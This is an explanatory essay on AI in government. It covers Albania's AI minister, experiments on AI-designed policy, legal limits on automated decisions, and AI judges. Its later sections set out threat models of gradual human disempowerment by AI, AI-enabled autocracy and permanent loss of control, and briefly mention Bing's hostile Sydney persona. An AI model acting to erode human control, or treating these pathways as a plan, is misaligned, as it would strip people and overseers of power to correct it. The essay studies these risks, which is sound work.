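On 11 September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar. Diella had started in January as a chatbot on the government's online portal, where it had recorded 972,000 interactions by September, according to the Albanian Government. Rama said it would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", Tirana Times reported in *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

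Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over the age of 18. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* reports that observers therefore regard the appointment as symbolic. In a speech to parliament a week later, the avatar answered such objections by saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). But the president's decree had made Rama himself responsible for Diella, so a human legally held the powers all along.

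Diella doesn't seem to have decided any tenders either. According to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026), it was still a chatbot in February 2026, and an IT expert saw no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. In the court case, the actor Anila Bisha is suing for €1 million over the use of her face and voice. She had agreed to their use for the chatbot for a year, but says nobody told her they would be used for a minister. The government says her claim has no basis.

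Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that nobody had been indicted by mid-August, and that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Later that month, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

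Even if every accused official turns out to be innocent, the case shows a flaw in Rama's argument. Although a chatbot can't take bribes, the people who choose its data and write its instructions can. A corrupt official could then blame the machine for the result.

Rama has since described a more modest role for Diella. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public needs a human institution and a named person behind it, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). On 17 November he presented a new procurement model in which Diella would oversee technical specifications and the evaluation of bids, and collect a firm's documents from more than 40 public registers, which would save the firm a lot of paperwork. People would still make the decisions. Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the system,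 14 months after it appointed Diella as the minister meant to run it. This account of the model comes from a government page, Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, and Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) confirms the date.

A second assistant, called Gjoni, will help with procurement, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. The government also planned to have 83 AI assistants for members of parliament by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* says they would summarise missed debates and suggest responses to opponents. Diella shows only that a government can give a machine an important title without giving it the job, though the new assistants may well be useful.

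### Experiments on political decisions

Controlled experiments are a better guide to whether AI can do political work, though their stakes are small. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an AI to design a rule for sharing money. Four players started each round with different numbers of coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among them.

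A simplified two-player version shows why the choice of rule is political. A rich player has ten coins and puts in five, while a poor player has two and puts in both. The fund grows from seven coins to 11.2.

| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player gets | Poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By share of own coins contributed | 3.7 | 7.5 |

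The researchers first built simulated players that behaved and voted like real ones, then trained the AI to win the simulated votes. Its rule was closest to the one in the last row, but it gave especially little to rich players who held back most of their coins. When real people tried this rule and a standard alternative, a majority voted for the AI's.

The AI found a popular policy that its designers had not written down, but the researchers had chosen popularity as the aim. A rule built to win majorities could also treat a minority badly every time. Koster and colleagues acknowledged this danger and said they were not arguing for government by AI.

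In a 2025 follow-up, an AI had to keep a shared pool of resources from running out. Players received resources from the pool and decided how much to give back. The AI learned to be generous when the pool was full and to penalise people briefly if they gave back too little. This produced more for the group, and more equally, than the standard rules did. The researchers then studied the AI's behaviour and wrote a similar rule that people could understand, which players liked better. If this worked for real policies, a machine could discover a good rule and a parliament could debate and pass it, without the machine holding power.

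*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes another DeepMind system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups wrote their views on a divisive British political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election, then revised the winning statement after the group criticised it.

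In experiments with a total of 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The groups were also less divided afterwards. However, the mediators were other participants, not professionals, and a statement that most people can accept may be vague or factually wrong. The system also never had to decide who got how much money.

Both original experiments used models that are now very old, so a current model could probably write better statements. The small stakes are harder to fix. Players who lost a few coins had no reason to lie for months, hire lobbyists or refuse to obey.

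### Where the law requires a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards.

An obvious way around Article 22 is to have a person approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on the score.

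By the same reasoning, a benefits officer who nearly always follows the software's recommendation may not count as a human decision-maker. That standard would be hard to meet with superintelligence because, as Danaher warns, officers can't check reasoning they can't follow. Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals, so it would not stop an AI from writing a national budget.

Germany has a stricter rule for its own officials. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, a machine may issue an official decision entirely by itself only if a law allows this and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. A computer can therefore work out a fixed benefit from a child's age, but it can't decide whether an unusual family deserves an exception, even if it would handle such cases better than any official.

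The German rule protects human judgement, but it may also encourage legislators to write laws that leave no room for that judgement. A parliament that wants cheap automated decisions can rewrite a flexible benefit as a rigid formula. Section 35a is also an ordinary law, so parliament could repeal it or allow machines more discretion in a particular field.

American law probably lets agencies hand more decisions to machines than most people assume. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue this in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), which answers the main constitutional and administrative objections. Congress may let an agency make decisions if it supplies an intelligible principle to guide them, and a machine-learning system needs a precisely stated goal anyway. To judge whether a procedure is fair, courts weigh what a person stands to lose, the risk of error and the cost of better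 safeguards, which favors a more accurate system. Agencies must also explain their decisions, but Coglianese and Lehr think it is often enough to disclose a system's purpose, data and test results rather than every step of its calculations.

MiDAS fits their argument. In 2019 a federal appeals court let some of the accused workers continue their lawsuit, which claimed that they had lost money without proper notice or a chance to respond. Human officials who did the same thing would have faced the same claim.

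The argument is weaker for government's largest choices. Somebody still has to decide how many innocent people may be accused for each guilty one caught, and Coglianese and Lehr accept that officials should make that decision.

### AI judges

The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks AI could eventually be a judge, and *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) proposes a test for when it is ready. Human judges and an AI write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts compares them without knowing who wrote which. If the panel finds the AI's opinions at least as persuasive as the humans', Volokh thinks we should be willing to let it decide cases. He doesn't think it matters whether the AI understands justice, because only the decision affects the people on trial.

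His case is strongest for people who can't afford to go to court. A tenant disputing a £600 deposit may give up if a hearing takes a year. A cheap, impartial ruling the same afternoon would be a big improvement, even without a human judge.

But an opinion can persuade experts and still be wrong. That risk is tolerable with human judges because they are all about equally persuasive, but a superintelligence might be able to write a convincing opinion for either side. Volokh's test would therefore become less informative as AI improved. A panel could check an ordinary case by looking for missed precedents or evidence, but in a hard case it has no known right answer to check the opinion against.

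One experiment suggests that AI might also judge quite differently from human judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to American federal judges. Those researchers had varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported him. The judges were swayed by sympathy and paid little attention to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. The experiment tested only one case and one model, which is now outdated, but a newer model's better reasoning alone wouldn't settle how merciful a judge should be.

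Courts already use AI for some of their work. A Colombian judge publicly used ChatGPT in a ruling in 2023, and the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom has consulted AI about the ordinary meaning of words. Schneier and Sanders note that judges may not have to disclose that they used AI. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors and later explained that their staff had used AI in drafting them.

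Official rules mostly allow this kind of help but keep the decision with a person. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for anything issued in their name. Interim guidance for American federal courts, from July 2025, warns against delegating decisions in cases to AI. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 that AI can't replace a judge's reasoning. China's Supreme People's Court is the most explicit about future systems, stating in its 2022 opinion on AI that machines must not replace judges however far the technology advances.

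Private arbitration is moving faster because the two sides can choose who settles their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. If builders and their clients are satisfied with the results, they may question whether they still need to pay for the human arbitrator.

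## How control could pass to AI without anyone deciding it

Governments have mostly adopted AI one office at a time, usually to save money or work faster. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders say this has happened "largely without our notice or consent". Some researchers think control of whole societies could pass to AI in much the same way, without a machine revolt or the kind of deliberate handover Scott Alexander defends.

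### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts with two reasons why firms and governments serve people as well as they do. One is that people make them do it, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that firms and governments can't manage without people. A car maker needs workers to build the cars and customers with wages to buy them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, which is one reason governments built schools and extended the vote. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

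AI could end it in four steps:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for workers, officials and soldiers.
2. Organisations that replace people outcompete those that keep them.
3. As organisations need people less, people lose their power over them.
4. Each organisation drifts towards other aims, and the drift in one makes it harder to correct the others.

In the second step, good intentions might not be enough to keep humans in control. A firm that wants a human to approve every investment will lose deals to one whose AI can commit in seconds. The firm also pays social security contributions for its staff but not for its software. Expectations can also speed up the shift to AI. If students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will train for it, and firms will then need the AI because they can't find accountants.

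States face similar pressure from rival states, particularly in war. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of this competition, which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. The pressure is much weaker on a benefits office or a finance ministry, where a government could keep human staff for decades if voters were willing to pay for them.

### How the losses could reinforce each other

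Kulveit and colleagues argue that if companies stop paying wages, the state can't solve the problem just by taxing them and giving everyone an income, even though people usually expect one part of society to correct another. Citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them for revenue. Today, a government that cut payments to a rebellious region would damage its own tax base, but after full automation the cut would save it money.

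Companies could also use their profits from AI to lobby against laws that protect human jobs, as tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence politicians and the public.

Culture is the third part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models adopt the same personality. Sydney did little harm, and one chatbot is weak evidence that culture could escape human control. The arguments about the economy and the state are much stronger.

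People might live comfortably while losing control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare this milder outcome to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider audience than ever but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in. In the worse outcome, wages collapse and AI then outbids people for land and energy, so they also lose the means to live.

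### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their income from the rents on a resource such as oil, without needing their citizens to work for it. Political scientists call them rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could make every government more like them.

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because they bring in taxes and profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason, since a ruler with oil earns nothing extra by building schools. AI would weaken it further, because it could also operate the oil wells and would never run out. Drago and Laine use this to answer those who expect human teachers to keep their jobs because parents want them. Even if parents do, someone still needs a reason to fund the schools.

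Oil wealth has not been a curse everywhere, and The Intelligence Curse includes some of the best counterexamples. From the 1970s, one autocrat ruled Oman for decades and another ruled Equatorial Guinea. Both later had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

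Norway did better still. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine credit the stable democracy and honest officials Norway had long before it found oil. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada grew rich partly from natural resources and stayed democratic, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They suggest the political curse may hold only in certain places or periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s.

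This is good news for countries that are already well-run democracies when AI arrives. But oil never replaced Norwegian workers. Most Norwegians still have jobs, pay tax and could go on strike. Norway is evidence that a democracy can survive having a large income that depends little on its citizens' work, but surviving when nobody's work matters would be much harder.

Iraq may be a better guide to what happens to jobs. According to the Belfer Center, its government employs about 40% of the workforce and pays them twice as much as private firms do, largely to distribute oil money. A government run by AI could likewise keep employing people in its ministries after their work had stopped having any effect.

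AI also differs from Norway's oil in that a competitor can build a better model at any time. Competition might therefore keep AI cheap and prevent anyone from living off the rents, which would weaken the prediction that a few companies will collect most of the money. But competition wouldn't help workers keep their bargaining power, because cheap AI would replace them sooner.

### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

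The threat of revolt gave Oman's rulers another reason to look after their people. Research that Drago and Laine cite finds that Gulf monarchs built welfare states where that threat was credible. Even where nobody can vote, a ruler who doesn't need taxes still needs soldiers to put down a revolt, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives.

AI might remove this check by letting autocrats watch or replace their subordinates, as Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. As for replacement, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters don't exist, and that they don't need a salary and won't get arrested. Such presenters also wouldn't protest on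 air, as a Russian television employee did in 2022 by walking onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign.

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that this would free a dictator from depending on people. Engineers would still have to maintain the AI, and the ruler couldn't judge whether they were doing it honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and eventually sold the throne to the highest bidder. During a coup, the engineers could delay an alert by a few hours or make a camera network fail, and nobody in the palace would know why. Russia has already made concessions to keep its technology workers. When they began leaving in 2022, the government exempted them from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

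Many autocrats would also have to rent their AI from abroad. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is relying on a giant data centre that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. In June 2026 an American order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June, which would have cut off any dictator whose police ran on them.

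Surveillance has limits of its own. Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that even when a government can see dissent, it still needs people to stop it, and they may disobey. Surveillance also produces false alarms. Suppose 4,000 people in a country of 40 million are planning a revolt, and a system correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else. It will flag 3,960 plotters and about 400,000 innocent people. Making the system less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more plotters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes Chinese authorities struggling with this choice, and the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* reports that flagging huge numbers of people has caused unrest.

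Even imperfect surveillance can do a lot of damage, though. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* says surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, and describes the vast system China uses against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

Most of these objections apply to AI that makes many mistakes and needs engineers. A superintelligence might maintain itself, distinguish people who are plotting from people who are only complaining, and control armed drones. The dictator would then depend on the machine, and might find its loyalty at least as hard to check as the engineers'. If it were loyal, the dictator would no longer need people who could refuse to carry out orders.

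### AI as a normal technology

The best-known opposing view is that people will stay in charge because AI will spread slowly, like electricity or the internet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that a breakthrough speeds up only the invention of new AI methods. People still have to build useful products, decide to use them, and then change laws and organisations, which takes much longer.

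People can have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. An AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis.

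Jobs can also survive heavy use of AI. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They think the main limits on AI's power are external, such as regulation and access to data, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

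This describes well how governments have adopted AI so far, as Albania's slow progress with its AI minister shows. But the usage figures are more than two years old. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a world without superintelligence, because they consider the idea of superintelligence incoherent as usually presented, and they say they don't know what comes after that world. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

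Gradual disempowerment could also happen under slow adoption, since it takes time by definition. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that a change can be slow and still be unlike any that earlier technologies caused. Electricity took decades to transform factories, but factories still needed workers afterward.

Even if people keep control, only a few of them may hold it. Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), warn that AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state. If those firms' owners gave all the orders, humans would still be in control, but that might not reassure voters.

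The two sides are closer on whether governments should have sweeping powers over AI companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose such powers and would rather strengthen society's defences in many places at once. Kulveit and colleagues have their own reason to be wary of such powers, since a state that controls the AI may need its citizens even less.

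### Whether people would push back

Societies seldom let something alarming continue for decades without resisting it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for including all the feedback that makes matters worse while omitting any that would slow the change, such as protests, strikes and new laws. People also react to what they expect, so fear of AI could cause a political upheaval before AI could do what they feared.

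People have successfully resisted automated systems before. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Chinese officials disliked Zero Trust so much that local governments began to withdraw it in 2019.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that people could see the problem and still fail to stop it, because any country that held back would fall behind the others. As AI gets better, companies also have more reason to evade laws that require humans to make decisions. Public anger doesn't always work quickly either, as Robodebt showed in Australia. But most voters never received a Robodebt letter, and they would find it harder to ignore losing their own jobs to AI.

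Jedlička is probably right that the process wouldn't be smooth, but conflict could either slow it or speed it up. A government that faced riots over unemployment might restrict AI, or it might buy AI for the police.

### Whether aligned AI would protect people

A more hopeful objection is that AI which faithfully served its users would defend them. A pensioner's AI could read a 900-page budget overnight, find the cut to her income and help her organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing such AI delegates to represent people.

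Workers could lose their bargaining power even if every AI served its user faithfully. Suppose a factory owner asks her AI whether to replace her staff. If her competitors are replacing theirs, an honest AI would tell her that she has to do the same or go bankrupt. Her competitors would get the same advice for the same reason.

Delegates might help solve this by negotiating agreements that people couldn't reach themselves. For example, the factories' AIs might agree on a pace of automation and check that everybody kept to it. But each side of an agreement has to offer something, so even a brilliant negotiator can't get much for a client whose work, taxes and military service nobody needs. Delegates would therefore be most useful early on, while firms and governments still needed people's cooperation.

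### Why the loss could be permanent

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk, although no single system or event would cause it. In its example, AI displaces workers until people can't afford to survive. There would be no faulty model to switch off, so governments would have to manage how society used AI and make sure people's needs were met.

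The loss of control might be permanent because it would weaken the tools people normally use to reverse political mistakes. Strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' work, and protesters might face police who were machines. Even terrible governments have needed people to grow food and carry guns, and have tended to collapse when they failed to keep those people alive. A state that ran on AI wouldn't depend on people in this way.

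Owning shares in AI companies might not be enough protection. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The likelihood of any of this is a matter of judgement. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that led to extinction. This is his own estimate and doesn't come from a model. The argument that the loss of control would be permanent can't be tested against history either, because no society has stopped needing its people. That is a reason to doubt any confident prediction, including that people could always take control back.

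### Signs that it is happening

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, and Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. The table lists their main suggestions and some reasons for caution.

| Sign | What would be worrying | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | A lasting fall from the roughly 60% that American workers have received for a century | People might receive other income and keep their political power |
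| Government revenue | Company taxes rising far above 11.5% of revenue, the average for rich countries in 2022 | Norway relies heavily on oil and is still a democracy |
| Company decisions | AI making most major decisions and spending money without approval | A manager may sign decisions that an AI really made |
| Media and relationships | AI producing most of what people read and watch, and replacing close friends | People may like the results and still think for themselves |
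| Law | Statutes so complex that legislators need AI to understand them | Many laws were hard to read before AI |
| Police and armies | Machines carrying out orders that used to need many people | Machines may do only the dangerous work |

None of these signs is conclusive by itself, but several appearing together would be more worrying, especially if AI companies were also gaining influence over the laws that regulate them.

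A more direct test is whether people can still take a decision back from a machine when they want to. Governments could record how often officials reject an AI's advice and what happens when they do. They could also switch a system off for a week to see whether staff can still do the work. Chinese officials passed a version of this test when they got rid of Zero Trust, although they were mostly protecting themselves from it.
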